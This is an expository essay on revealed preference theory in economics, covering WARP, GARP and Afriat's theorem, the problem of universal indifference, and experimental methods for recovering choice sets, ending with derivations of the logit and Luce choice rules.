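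When some menus are missing, choices can satisfy WARP and still contradict each other. Suppose the diner's full lists are {a} from {a, b}, {b} from {b, c} and {c} from {a, c}, and the canteen never serves all three dishes together. No two of these menus share more than one dish, so the lists cannot violate WARP. But they imply that a is better than b, b is better than c and c is better than a, which no transitive preference allows. In 1966 the mathematical economist Marcel Richter addressed such cases with the congruence axiom, which forbids cycles of any length in which at least one step is a strict rejection. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, restate his result that this axiom is necessary and sufficient for a preference to generate the lists, for any collection of menus.

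A defender of Erna could reply that taking the last apple is rude and taking one of several pieces of fruit is not, so the two menus offered her different options that happen to look alike. On that description, her choices violate no consistency condition. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues from similar cases that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. That seems right about Erna, since her choices make sense only to someone who knows about table manners. But the reply needs a limit, because if an analyst may redescribe every option according to the menu it came from, no two menus share an option, and alpha, beta and WARP can never fail.

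### One choice from each menu

In practice, nobody sees the whole list, because an analyst observes at most one choice from a menu at a time, as Balakrishnan and colleagues point out. In their experience, some alert student in the first-year doctoral course always asks how anyone could observe the lists. They say that many prominent textbooks avoid the issue or assume that every list has only one member.

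Suppose the analyst sees the diner take a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. These are the same dishes as in the cycle above, but they are now single choices, and she may have been willing to take the other dish each time. These choices still rule out strict preferences, which would require a to be better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, but they don't rule out preferences that allow ties. If ties are allowed, the choices show only that a is at least as good as b, b at least as good as c, and c at least as good as a. By transitivity, she is then indifferent between all three. Her lists are therefore {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, and each dish she took is on the corresponding list.

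The same defence works for any record of single choices. If someone is indifferent between all options, her list is always the whole menu, so it includes whatever she takes. Single choices never show that she was unwilling to take an option. The defence would fail if the analyst could see her whole list and it was {a} from the menu {a, b}, because that would show she was unwilling to take b.

*A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013) makes the difference precise by representing a record as the collection of all choice correspondences that could have produced it. If the agent takes a from {a, b}, the list for that menu could be {a} or {a, b}, so the three choices in the cycle leave $2^3 = 8$ combinations of lists. Only one of the eight, with a tie on every menu, comes from a complete and transitive preference. A record refutes the hypothesis only if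 none of its combinations comes from such a preference, and the combination with ties everywhere is always available.

Seeing one choice per menu instead of the whole list loses information. With three dishes, there are four menus with more than one dish: three pairs and the full menu. Each pair has three possible lists and the full menu has seven, which makes $3^3 \times 7 = 189$ possible records of whole lists, compared with $2^3 \times 3 = 24$ possible records of single choices.

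| What the analyst sees | Hypothesis | Possible records | Records allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lists | Complete, transitive preference | 189 | 13 |
| Whole lists | Maximal options, incomparability allowed | 189 | 19 |
| One choice per menu | Strict ranking, no ties | 24 | 6 |
| One choice per menu | Complete, transitive preference, ties allowed | 24 | 24 |

Allowing incomparability lets the model fit only six more records of whole lists, all with the same structure as the traveller's. But if the analyst sees only single choices, a model that allows ties fits every possible record, so no observation could prove it wrong.

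In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak (1958) listed ways a theorist might respond when people choose differently on different occasions. The theorist could say that the subject made mistakes, or that the experimenter wrongly treated two options as the same. (A dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes may be different options.) The theorist could also count every reversal and every cycle as indifference, but Davidson and Marschak warned that this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". They preferred to build probabilities of choice into the theory itself.

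The diner's twenty lunches, all from the same menu, illustrate the warning. If she made no mistakes and her tastes did not change, her single lunch of c means that all three dishes must be equally good, even though she almost never chooses c over her two favourites.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, reply that the warning holds only if analysts are careless about which options they allow to tie. Their 308 subjects in Britain and Germany faced 15 menus of money lotteries five times each and could also avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. They looked for the preference that best matched each person's choices, restricting which groups of lotteries could count as tied and requiring strict preferences between the groups. About a quarter of the subjects behaved as utility maximisers through all 75 decisions, and about half of these revealed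 at least one indifference between different lotteries. If any reversal could have counted as a tie, everyone who made a choice each time would have qualified as a utility maximiser. Their method needs repeated choices from the same menu, so it cannot be applied to a single record of the cycle.

### What restores the content

To rule out universal indifference, the analyst needs some strict preference that does not come from the choices under test. The small bonus in the test for incomparability provides one, if everyone prefers having the bonus to not having it. Dohmen and Gerasimou's lotteries provide another. One lottery dominates a second if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that sum, and for some sum a better chance. Someone who prefers more money to less should list only the dominant lottery, so taking the other even once counts against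 her. Nishimura and colleagues generalize the idea by adding to the model an ordering that ranks some options as unambiguously better than others. They note that without such an ordering, consistency in single choices imposes no restriction.

In consumer choice, the ordering comes from the assumption that more is better, though a weaker assumption, local non-satiation, is enough. Under local non-satiation, every basket of goods has a better one very close to it, so a shopper can't be indifferent between all baskets.

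The assumption lets us infer a strict preference when a shopper could have spent less. If she buys basket x when basket y costs no more, economists call x "revealed preferred" to y. If y costs strictly less, x is "strictly revealed preferred" to y. Buying y would have left her with money, so by the assumption she could have afforded a slightly different basket z that is better than y. She chose x when she could afford z, so x is at least as good as z and therefore better than y, not tied with it.

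Suppose a shopper buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, she buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2). When the prices are 2 and 1, she buys (2, 1).

| Prices | Basket bought | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |

Each time she spent 5, and the other basket would have cost 4. On the first occasion she bought (1, 2) when she could have bought (2.5, 1.25), which also cost 5 and has more of both goods than (2, 1). So (1, 2) is at least as good as (2.5, 1.25), which is better than (2, 1). On the second occasion she bought (2, 1) when she could have bought (1.25, 2.5), which also cost 5 and has more of both goods than (1, 2), so (2, 1) must be better than (1, 2). Each basket would have to be better than the other, which is impossible if her preferences are stable and she prefers more to less.

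The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids all contradictions of this kind, including those that run through many purchases. As *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) states it, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, the second basket must not be strictly revealed preferred to the first. The shopper's two purchases violate GARP with the shortest possible chain. Dziewulski and colleagues note that checking pairs of purchases is always enough when there are only two goods.

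GARP still permits ties. Suppose both prices are 1 on two occasions, and the shopper buys (1, 2) on one and (2, 1) on the other. Each basket cost 3 both times, so each is revealed preferred to the other, but neither strictly, and she may be indifferent. The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP), the corresponding test for a preference that picks out exactly one best basket from every budget, forbids this record. These two observations therefore refute a single-choice model of the shopper but not a set-valued one.

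Violating GARP is enough to refute the hypothesis that the shopper maximises a locally non-satiated preference. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that it is also the only way for a finite record of purchases to do so. Write $p^t$ for the prices on occasion $t$ and $x^t$ for the basket bought. Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski and colleagues present it, states that the purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there are numbers $u^t$ and strictly positive numbers $\lambda^t$ such that

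$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\quad\text{for all } s,t$$

Here $u^t$ stands for the utility of the basket bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda^t$ for what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper. The expression $p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)$ is the difference in cost between the two baskets at the prices of occasion $t$. In the example, this difference is $4-5=-1$ both times, so the inequalities become

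$$u^2\le u^1-\lambda^1,\qquad u^1\le u^2-\lambda^2$$

Adding the inequalities gives $\lambda^1+\lambda^2\le 0$, which is impossible if both numbers are positive. If $\lambda$ could be zero, equal values of $u$ would satisfy the inequalities for any record. This solution represents an agent who is indifferent among all options, and requiring $\lambda$ to be positive excludes it.

When suitable numbers do exist, they yield a utility function for every basket, including those the shopper never bought:

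$$U(x)=\min_t\{u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\}$$

This function is continuous, strictly increasing and concave, which roughly means that the shopper likes mixtures at least as much as extremes. So if some locally non-satiated preference fits a finite record of purchases, a preference with all these properties fits it too. Economists therefore take no extra risk with such data when they assume concavity, though they do take a risk when they assume that more is better.

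That assumption can fail for mundane reasons. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of goods sold only in whole units. At prices 3 and 2 a shopper buys one unit of the first good, and at prices 2 and 3 she buys one unit of the second. Each time she bought the more expensive good, which violates GARP. But if she cares only about the total number of units, neither choice was a mistake, because the one coin she would have saved could not buy anything. Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 that GARP becomes a valid test again if she can spend the change on some divisible good, even one the analyst never observes. The example with baskets (1, 2) and (2, 1) doesn't need a divisible good, because the coin she would have saved could have bought a third unit of the first good on the first occasion and a third unit of the second good on the second.

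A violation of GARP also refutes the joint assumption that the shopper's tastes stayed the same between the two purchases, that she was shopping for the same household, and that she made no mistakes. In 1973, Afriat proposed measuring the mistakes by the share of her budget she would have to be wasting, which is 20 per cent in the example. If the analyst counts a basket as strictly worse only when it costs less than 80 per cent of what she spent, the contradiction disappears, because 4 is exactly 80 per cent of 5. The analyst has to fix this allowance in advance, or it becomes another way to excuse any record.

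Satisfying GARP isn't always strong evidence either. If the shopper had bought (2, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), she would have spent 4 each time, and the other basket would have cost 5. She would have satisfied GARP, but neither purchase would have revealed a preference between the two baskets.

### Is an unrefutable hypothesis still useful?

An economist could accept all of this and reply that "she maximises some preference" is meant as a framework for stating hypotheses, not as a hypothesis to be tested by itself. Balakrishnan and colleagues take a similar view of choice correspondences, calling them "analytic constructs" that remain valuable to economic theory although nobody can observe them directly.

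The shopper example supports this reply. Economists can start by assuming only that she maximises some preference. If they add local non-satiation, they get GARP, and if they also require a unique best basket, they get SARP. They can work out which purchases would refute each version, and Afriat's theorem shows that assuming concavity doesn't change the answer. Without the common framework, it would be hard to tell which assumption a given record of purchases had refuted.

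But if we accept this reply, a good fit is no longer evidence for the model. Every possible record of single choices fits some preference with ties, so the diner's record gives us no reason to believe that she maximises anything. The data can support only a version of the model with added restrictions. The philosopher Don Ross, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends revealed preference theory on the ground that it measures structures "nonredundantly relevant to explanation and prediction". Universal indifference fails that standard because knowing that the diner might take anything on the menu adds nothing to knowing what is on it.

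How damaging this is depends partly on what one takes preferences to be. Some economists hold that a preference only summarizes a pattern in someone's choices. On that view, universal indifference is an empty summary because it fits every pattern equally well. Others, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that preferences are states of mind. The diner then either is or is not indifferent between a and c, and her answer when asked is evidence of which is true. This makes universal indifference an ordinary claim that is very probably false, although records of single choices are too weak to refute it.

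If a shopper violates GARP, an economist can therefore drop the assumption that more is better and still claim that the shopper maximises some preference. But unless another assumption replaces it, that claim is consistent with the shopper buying anything she can afford on her next visit.

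## Can the set be measured when only one choice is seen at a time?

Economists define most kinds of irrational choice by conditions on whole lists, but an observer sees only one option chosen at a time. Balakrishnan and colleagues treat this as a practical obstacle, because nobody can test for those kinds of irrationality without the lists.

Seeing only one choice per person can also lead to bad decisions. Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, imagines an island whose only pizza cook wants to cut his menu to one pizza. Half the islanders are indifferent between vegetarian and four-cheese and like ham less. The other half are indifferent between ham and four-cheese and like vegetarian less. The cook should keep four-cheese, because it is among everyone's favourites. But suppose 40 per cent of the islanders order vegetarian, 35 per cent ham and 25 per cent four-cheese. If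 the cook goes by sales, he will keep vegetarian, which half the islanders like least.

Researchers have tried to recover the set of options a person would choose either by offering the same menu many times and counting the choices, or by letting people name several options at once.

### Counting repeated choices

A standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green describes the list as the options we would see a person choose if they faced the same menu repeatedly. Balakrishnan and colleagues turn that description into a two-stage method. The analyst first assumes she knows the true probability of every choice and decides how probable an option must be to count as choosable. She then allows for having seen only a limited number of choices.

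The first stage uses a rule that Fishburn introduced in 1978. An option counts as choosable if its probability is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the probability of the most-chosen option:

$$C_\lambda(S)=\{x\in S : P(x,S)\ge \lambda \max_{y\in S}P(y,S)\}$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in Afriat's inequalities.) The two extremes are $\lambda=1$, which lists only the most probable options, and $\lambda=0$, which lists every option with a positive probability.

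Suppose the diner's twenty lunches reflect her true probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for dishes a, b and c. Dish b is about 0.36 times as probable as a, and dish c about 0.07 times. Her list is {a} if $\lambda$ is above 0.36, {a, b} if it is between 0.07 and 0.36, and the whole menu if it is below 0.07.

Because the rule compares each option with the favourite, duplicates can distort its results. In an example from Balakrishnan and colleagues, a person chooses x from the pair {x, y} 20 per cent of the time. When a duplicate of y joins the menu, she still chooses x 20 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the two copies. She chooses x a quarter as often as the favourite from the small menu and half as often from the large one. With $\lambda=0.4$, x is choosable from the large menu but not from the small one. This violates alpha, the condition that a choosable option should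 remain choosable when other options are removed, although the person's tastes have not changed. The analyst can avoid the problem by counting the copies as one option, but must first recognise that they are copies.

Balakrishnan and colleagues derive the rule from four conditions on how an analyst should turn probabilities into lists:

1. Anonymity: the list for a menu depends only on the choice probabilities for that menu, so two people with the same probabilities get the same list.
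2. Monotonicity across pairs: if an option that a person takes from one pair 30 per cent of the time counts as choosable, so does any option she takes from another pair at least 30 per cent of the time.
3. Continuity on pairs: if both options count as choosable when the less popular one has a probability of 31 per cent, 30.1 per cent, 30.01 per cent and so on, both count at exactly 30 per cent too.
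4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the odds between an option and the favourite are the same on a large menu as when only those two are on offer, the option is choosable from both menus or from neither. Probabilities of 20 and 60 per cent on the large menu, for instance, give the same odds as 25 and 75 per cent in the pair.

A method that never lists an option with zero probability satisfies all four conditions exactly when it is Fishburn's rule for some $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The first three conditions give a single cut-off for all pairs. The proof extends this cut-off to a larger menu by introducing a second person who has the same probabilities on that menu and whose odds between any two of its options equal the ratio of those probabilities. The fourth condition determines her list from her pairs, and by anonymity the first person's list must be the same.

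One could reasonably reject some of these conditions. Anonymity stops the analyst from using a person's carelessness on other menus to decide whether a rare choice on this one was a mistake. The fourth condition can seem too strict for large menus. If someone takes x a third of the time when the only alternative is y, then $\lambda=0.5$ makes x choosable. If she instead has eight options, and takes y 30 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, x is no longer choosable. An analyst who dislikes that result could use a lower $\lambda$ for larger menus, but that would mean giving up the fourth condition.

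### The test for a limited number of choices

Real records are short, so the second stage is a statistical test. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that each choice is an independent draw with the same probabilities. In a pair, an option with probability $p$ is choosable if $p\ge\lambda(1-p)$, which is the same as

$$p\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The analyst supposes that the option's true probability is exactly at this cut-off, and uses the binomial distribution to work out how often a person would then take it as rarely as she did. If the answer is 5 per cent or less, the analyst drops the option from the list. Otherwise she keeps it. For 20 repetitions of a pair, their thresholds imply the following:

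| $\lambda$ | Cut-off for the true probability | Choices out of 20 needed to stay on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 6 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 |

Suppose someone took an option 3 times out of 20. At $\lambda=0.5$ the cut-off is a third. A person who takes an option a third of the time would take it 3 times or fewer in about 6 per cent of such records, so the analyst keeps it on the list. At $\lambda=0.7$ the cut-off is 41 per cent. A person who takes an option that often would take it 3 times or fewer in only about 1 per cent of such records, so the analyst drops it.

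The two analysts have the same record but disagree about how often a person might take an option by mistake. The counts cannot show which of them is right, so the analyst has to choose $\lambda$. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest a higher value when people choose under time pressure or for small stakes, and a lower one when even rare choices are likely to be deliberate.

The test also tends to produce longer lists when data are scarce. If a person has faced a pair six times or fewer, any option she chose even once stays on the list, whatever the value of $\lambda$. With 50 repetitions and $\lambda=1$, an option must be chosen at least 19 times to stay. At least 90 per cent of the time, the list for a pair includes every option that is truly choosable at the chosen $\lambda$, but it may include others as well. A tie in a short experiment may therefore result only from having too few repetitions.

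On larger menus, the analyst takes an option's count and subtracts $\lambda$ times the count of its most popular rival. Balakrishnan and colleagues illustrate this with one subject from an experiment on gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972. From three gambles, the subject took x twice, y 13 times and z 15 times. With $\lambda=0.6$, the statistic for x is $2-0.6\times15=-7$. If x were just choosable, a result this low would occur only about 2.4 per cent of the time, so the list is {y, z}. Yet the subject had taken x from the pair {x, z} 7 times out of 20, which is enough to list both. So x is choosable alongside z but not when y is added, which violates WARP. At this $\lambda$, three of the eight subjects violated WARP at least once across choices about gambles, dot patterns and college applicants.

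### How the cut-off changes the verdict

Tversky's better-known experiment, from 1969, offered eight people every pair from a set of five gambles, 20 times each. From the first gamble to the last, the prize fell from 5 to 4 in equal steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Tversky expected people to choose by prize between neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked alike, and by chance of winning between gambles further apart. Their choices could then form a cycle, with each gamble chosen over the next but the last chosen over the first.

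Economists often cite Tversky's results as evidence of cyclical choice. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that Tversky tested a different property, weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if someone takes x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, they also take x over z at least half the time. But a person who takes x over y 55 per cent of the time may regard both as choosable. Someone can therefore take x over y, y over z and z over x more than half the time each without having cyclical strict preferences.

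They therefore combined Tversky's data with data from 18 people in a 2011 replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, and inferred the lists of all 26 people. Because the data contain only pairs, testing the lists against WARP means checking whether they form a transitive ranking.

| $\lambda$ | People whose lists passed, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 |

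The share of consistent people is 58 per cent or 31 per cent, depending on $\lambda$. The share does not necessarily fall as $\lambda$ rises, because dropping an option from a list can remove an inconsistency as well as create one. One subject passed at 0.3 and failed at 0.5, while another failed at 0.3 and passed at 0.5. People can also violate one property without violating the other. At $\lambda=0.5$, five people violated only weak stochastic transitivity and five others violated only WARP.

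Some of the inconsistency can come from the cut-off itself. Suppose that on every menu a diner is twice as likely to take a as b, and twice as likely to take b as c. Her choices satisfy Luce's Choice Axiom exactly. With $\lambda=0.4$, her list is {a, b} when the menu is {a, b}, {b, c} when it is {b, c}, {a} when it is {a, c}, and {a, b} when it is {a, b, c}. These lists violate WARP because b and c are both listed when only those two are available, but only b stays on the list when a is added. If $\lambda$ were 0.6, each list would contain one dish and WARP would hold.

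Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure of stochastic rationality doesn't require the analyst to choose a $\lambda$. Lists count as rational if some preference, possibly an incomplete one, generates them, since a rational person's choices may vary simply because she is undecided. One person's choices count as at least as rational as another's if her Fishburn lists are rational at every positive $\lambda$ at which the other's are.

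The diner in the last example passes at every $\lambda$. At 0.4, for instance, all her lists can be generated by an incomplete preference on which a is better than c and b is comparable with neither. Suppose a second diner chooses a over b, b over c and c over a two thirds of the time each, and chooses each dish equally often from the full menu. The second diner's lists contain every dish on the menu when $\lambda$ is 0.5 or lower, but form a strict cycle when it is higher, so the first diner is the more rational of the two.

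This seems a better use of the rule than reporting how many people are rational at one value of $\lambda$, though it leaves some people unranked. If the analyst required complete preferences, neither of the two subjects whose verdicts changed in opposite directions would count as more rational than the other.

### Paying people to name every option

Bouacida's pay-for-certainty method avoids repeated choices by letting a subject select as many options from a menu as she likes. She receives one of the selected options at random, plus a small bonus that rises with the share of the menu she selects. The bonus gives her a reason to select all of her best options. Without it, a subject indifferent between her two best options could select only one and lose nothing.

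The bonus can also lead her to add a slightly worse dish. Suppose she judges a random draw by its average value, values a and b at 100 cents each, and earns a bonus of one cent for selecting all three dishes or two thirds of a cent for selecting two. Selecting only a and b is then worth about 100.67 cents. If c is worth 99.5 cents, selecting all three is worth about 100.83 cents (an average of 99.83 plus the one-cent bonus), so she adds c. If c is worth 98 cents, selecting all three is worth only about 100.33 cents, so she leaves it out.

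Bouacida therefore had people choose from each menu both with and without a one-cent bonus. In theory, people choose only best options without the bonus, though perhaps not all of them, and choose all the best options with it, perhaps along with some others. If the two selections match, they are exactly the set of best options.

The options were four paid tasks: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying and a memory exercise. Bouacida chose tasks because earlier work had found strong preferences between them, which would make ties less likely. The 214 subjects chose from all 11 menus of two or more tasks. For 18 per cent of them, the selections with and without a bonus agreed on every menu, which gives their lists exactly. For another 40 per cent, the selection without a bonus was always contained in the one with it, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each list. The rest broke this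 pattern, most of them on only one or two menus, perhaps by mistake.

About 54 per cent of all selections were ties, meaning they contained more than one task, and only 15 per cent of subjects always selected a single task when there was no bonus. Some ties probably arose because subjects knew too little about the tasks. Bouacida gave some subjects a one-sentence description of each task, showed others a video and let a third group practise. Subjects who knew more reported fewer ties, but ties remained common even after practice.

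| Choices tested | Share consistent with WARP |
|---|---|
| Lists known exactly | 97% |
| Lists known only within bounds | 92% |
| All selections with the one-cent bonus | 40% |
| Single choices, when subjects had to name one task | 57% |

The two highest figures overstate how well the standard model fits. The people whose lists are known exactly gave the same answers under both payment schemes, so they were probably more careful than most. Those with bounded lists count as consistent if any set of lists between the bounds satisfies WARP, so some people whose actual lists violate it may be counted as consistent. The difference between 40 and 57 per cent doesn't show that choosing several tasks makes people less rational, because whole lists give people more ways to be inconsistent than single choices do, as the counts for three dishes showed.

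Bouacida also tried weaker models on the selections with a bonus. Allowing for incomplete preferences, or for differences too small to notice, explained the selections of hardly any more people. Bouacida reports that 96 per cent of people fit a model in which they have one stable ranking but apply it less strictly on some menus than on others. That flexibility makes the model easier to satisfy, though Bouacida argues that it still rules out many possible records.

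### Five rounds of the same lotteries

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) give a fuller account of the lottery experiment they used to answer Davidson and Marschak's warning about indifference. The 308 subjects got no feedback over the five rounds of 15 menus, and postponing a choice cost them 50 pence or cents if that decision was selected for payment. The menus appeared in the same order in the first and last rounds.

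Dohmen and Gerasimou list every lottery that a subject took from a menu at least once. This is Fishburn's rule with $\lambda=0$. For pairs, it also agrees with Balakrishnan and colleagues' test at every other $\lambda$, because five repetitions are too few for the test to drop an option that the subject took even once.

Of the 308 people, 80 had combined lists that fitted a complete and transitive preference throughout. Of those 80, 34 always behaved as if they had a strict ranking, and the other 46 fitted only if the preference included at least one tie. Indifference therefore accounts for about one in six of the 274 people who did not follow one strict ranking throughout. Ties alone cannot explain the choices of the remaining 228, and 220 of the 308 had combined lists that violated WARP.

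Many people became more consistent as the experiment went on:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted a strict ranking | 34% | 42% | 46.5% | 52% | 57.5% |
| Violated WARP | 60% | 49% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 31.5% |
| Postponed at least once | 16% | 15% | 15% | 15.5% | 15% |
| Average seconds per decision | 20.7 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

Indifference doesn't seem to have driven the improvement. Dohmen and Gerasimou found that the number of people with a strict ranking rose from 57 in the first two rounds combined to 108 in the last two, while the number whose choices fitted a ranking with ties went from 29 to 27.

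At the end, they asked people which lottery they now preferred from each pair where their first-round and last-round choices differed. Weighted across the pairs, 71 per cent of the answers named the last-round choice, 25.5 per cent the first-round choice, and 3.5 per cent were "I don't know". This suggests that many people had corrected a mistake or made up their minds, because if most of the reversals had been ties, the two choices should have been named about equally often. Some people, though, may have stood by what they remembered choosing most recently.

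Dohmen and Gerasimou's latest revision, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (December 2025), reports the same overall pattern but describes people as converging to utility maximisation instead of learning it. "Converging" is the safer word, because someone who settles into a habit also becomes faster and more consistent.

Ties may not be the only explanation for a record, even when they fit it perfectly. Of the 80 consistent people, 65 also satisfied the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou tested for a random utility model, in which a person always takes the best option but her utilities vary between occasions. The other 15 chose faster, averaging 10.3 seconds against 12.6 for the 65. Dohmen and Gerasimou used that difference to sort the 65, and classed 40 as more likely to have stable preferences with ties. The comparison group had only 15 people, so this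 evidence is suggestive at best.

### Ties that come and go

Both methods treat a tie as something a person either has or lacks. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, tested this with lines on a screen, where the experimenter knows which option is better. In each of 12 pairs, one line was 240 pixels long and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Duffy and Smith told their 113 subjects that the lines always differed, and paid them more for selecting longer lines. Each subject saw every pair ten times. Five times she had to pick a line, and the other five times she could instead let the computer flip a coin.

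| Difference in length | Forced choice: longer line | Coin available: longer line | Coin available: coin flip | Coin available: shorter line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 281 | 259 | 105 | 201 |
| 7 pixels | 419 | 376 | 85 | 104 |
| 20 pixels | 545 | 522 | 34 | 9 |
| 30 pixels | 557 | 547 | 12 | 6 |

Each row covers 565 forced choices and 565 choices with the coin available. Indifference was "thick", meaning that small changes in length didn't end it. People asked for the coin almost as often at 7 pixels as at 1. Indifference was also random. In 518 cases, a subject asked for the coin at least once in her five views of a pair, but she asked for it every time in only 3 of these. With the closest pair, forced choices were no better than chance, yet only one of the 113 subjects asked for the coin all five times.

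If the same holds for tasks or gift cards, a list that somebody ticks once is itself a sample. Someone who reports a tie between a and b on two occasions out of five poses the same problem as someone who chooses b on two occasions out of five. The analyst again needs a cut-off for how often someone must report a tie before it counts.

The evidence is a limited guide to preferences, because subjects who could not see a one-pixel difference were unsure which line paid more but did not value the two payments equally. They also had little reason to ask for the coin, since picking a line blindly gave them the same chance of the better payment. Bouacida's bonus is meant to correct this weak incentive. Duffy and Smith's figures may therefore understate how often people saw no difference and make their reports look more erratic than their perceptions were.

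### Do the methods change what they measure?

Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that designs with special payments or extra options may introduce distortions of their own, and that nobody can apply them to ordinary data or to experiments already run. A person who selects two options for a random draw may also do so because they prefer the draw to either option, as people who randomise deliberately do, rather than because they find both options best.

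Bouacida replies that most earlier designs distorted the answer in the other direction. If selecting several options, postponing the choice or delegating it costs money, an indifferent person does best to name one option, so the experimenter sees too few ties. Paying a bonus risks producing too many, but running the experiment both with and without it at least bounds the error. This seems the best answer available for the 58 per cent of subjects whose selections met the theory's requirements, but for the other 42 per cent the bounds contradict each other.

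When people can postpone a choice, it can also be hard to tell why they do so. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 192 of the 486 postponements concerned a single pair of lotteries, and 20 people postponed that choice all five times. Neither lottery in the pair was clearly safer than the other, so people may have been unable to compare them. But the pair also had the most awkward probabilities and the lowest expected prizes, so some people may have thought the choice not worth the effort. Dohmen and Gerasimou concede this, and also point out that postponing stayed equally common over the five rounds, which suggests that people did not postpone merely because the task was unfamiliar.

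Repetition needs no special payments, but it relies on the probabilities staying the same. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects became more consistent over the rounds, while Duffy and Smith's became less likely to pick the longer line as their trials went on. The binomial test cannot detect either change, because it uses only totals. Suppose the diner tries b on her first three lunches from the menu {a, b}, decides that she dislikes it, and takes a on the next seventeen. With $\lambda=0.5$, the test keeps b on her list, just as it would if she had spread those three choices over the twenty lunches, even though the order shows that she has stopped choosing b.

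## What do choice probabilities add, and where do they come from?

An analyst who turns twenty recorded lunches into a list discards how often the diner chose each dish. A probability model keeps those frequencies and predicts future ones. Suppose the canteen cook wants to plan for the diner's next 100 lunches. He can conclude from the list {a, b} only that he needn't make c for her. The logit rule with a precision of 1 predicts about 47 lunches of a, 47 of b and 6 of c.

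Probabilities also change gradually when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the menu is {a, c}, dish a has a utility of 10, and the cook keeps improving c.

| Utility of c | Optimiser's list | Logit probability of c, precision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | {a} | 0.119 |
| 9 | {a} | 0.269 |
| 9.9 | {a} | 0.475 |
| 10 | {a, c} | 0.5 |
| 10.1 | {c} | 0.525 |
| 11 | {c} | 0.731 |

The list switches from a to c between 9.9 and 10.1, although the diner might hardly taste the difference. Her logit probability of taking c rises by only 5 percentage points.

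Choice probabilities may also measure how strongly she prefers one dish to another, depending on what produces them. For example, a split of 88 to 12 suggests a stronger preference than one of 52 to 48.

### Two ways to derive the logit rule

In a random utility model, the diner always takes the dish she values most at that moment, but her valuations fluctuate. The total utility of dish x is $U(x)=u(x)+\varepsilon(x)$, where $u(x)$ is stable and $\varepsilon(x)$ is a random shock, such as a passing mood. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with normally distributed shocks. The logit rule follows if the shocks are instead independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, for which

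$$\Pr(\varepsilon(x)\le t)=\exp(-e^{-\beta t})$$

To see why, imagine that each dish has an alarm clock that rings at time $T(x)=e^{-\beta U(x)}$. A higher total utility makes the clock ring earlier, so the diner takes the dish whose clock rings first. The chance that a clock is still silent at time $t$ is

$$\Pr(T(x)>t)=\Pr\!\left(U(x)<-\frac{\ln t}{\beta}\right)=\exp(-t\,e^{\beta u(x)})$$

Such a clock rings at a constant rate of $e^{\beta u(x)}$, so its chance of ringing in the next instant is proportional to that rate, however long it has gone without ringing. Whenever the first ring comes, the chance that it comes from x's clock is therefore x's rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the logit rule.

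Luce's derivation needs no shocks. It assumes that every option has some chance on every menu and that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Take c as a yardstick, and let $w(x)$ be the odds of x against c, with $w(c)=1$. On a menu with x, y and c, the odds of x against y must be $w(x)/w(y)$, and by assumption they are the same on every other menu containing x and y. The probabilities on any menu are therefore proportional to the weights $w$, and because they add up to 1,

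$$P(x,S)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}w(y)}$$

Writing each weight as $e^{\beta u(x)}$ gives the logit rule. The diner's weights are about 7.39 for a and b and 1 for c, so a has a probability of 7.39 out of 15.78, or 0.468, as before. In this derivation utility only summarises the odds, whereas in the random utility model it is part of a mental process. Luce's assumption is also hard to check because, according to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, his 1959 characterisation requires data from every possible menu, which few experiments or surveys can collect.

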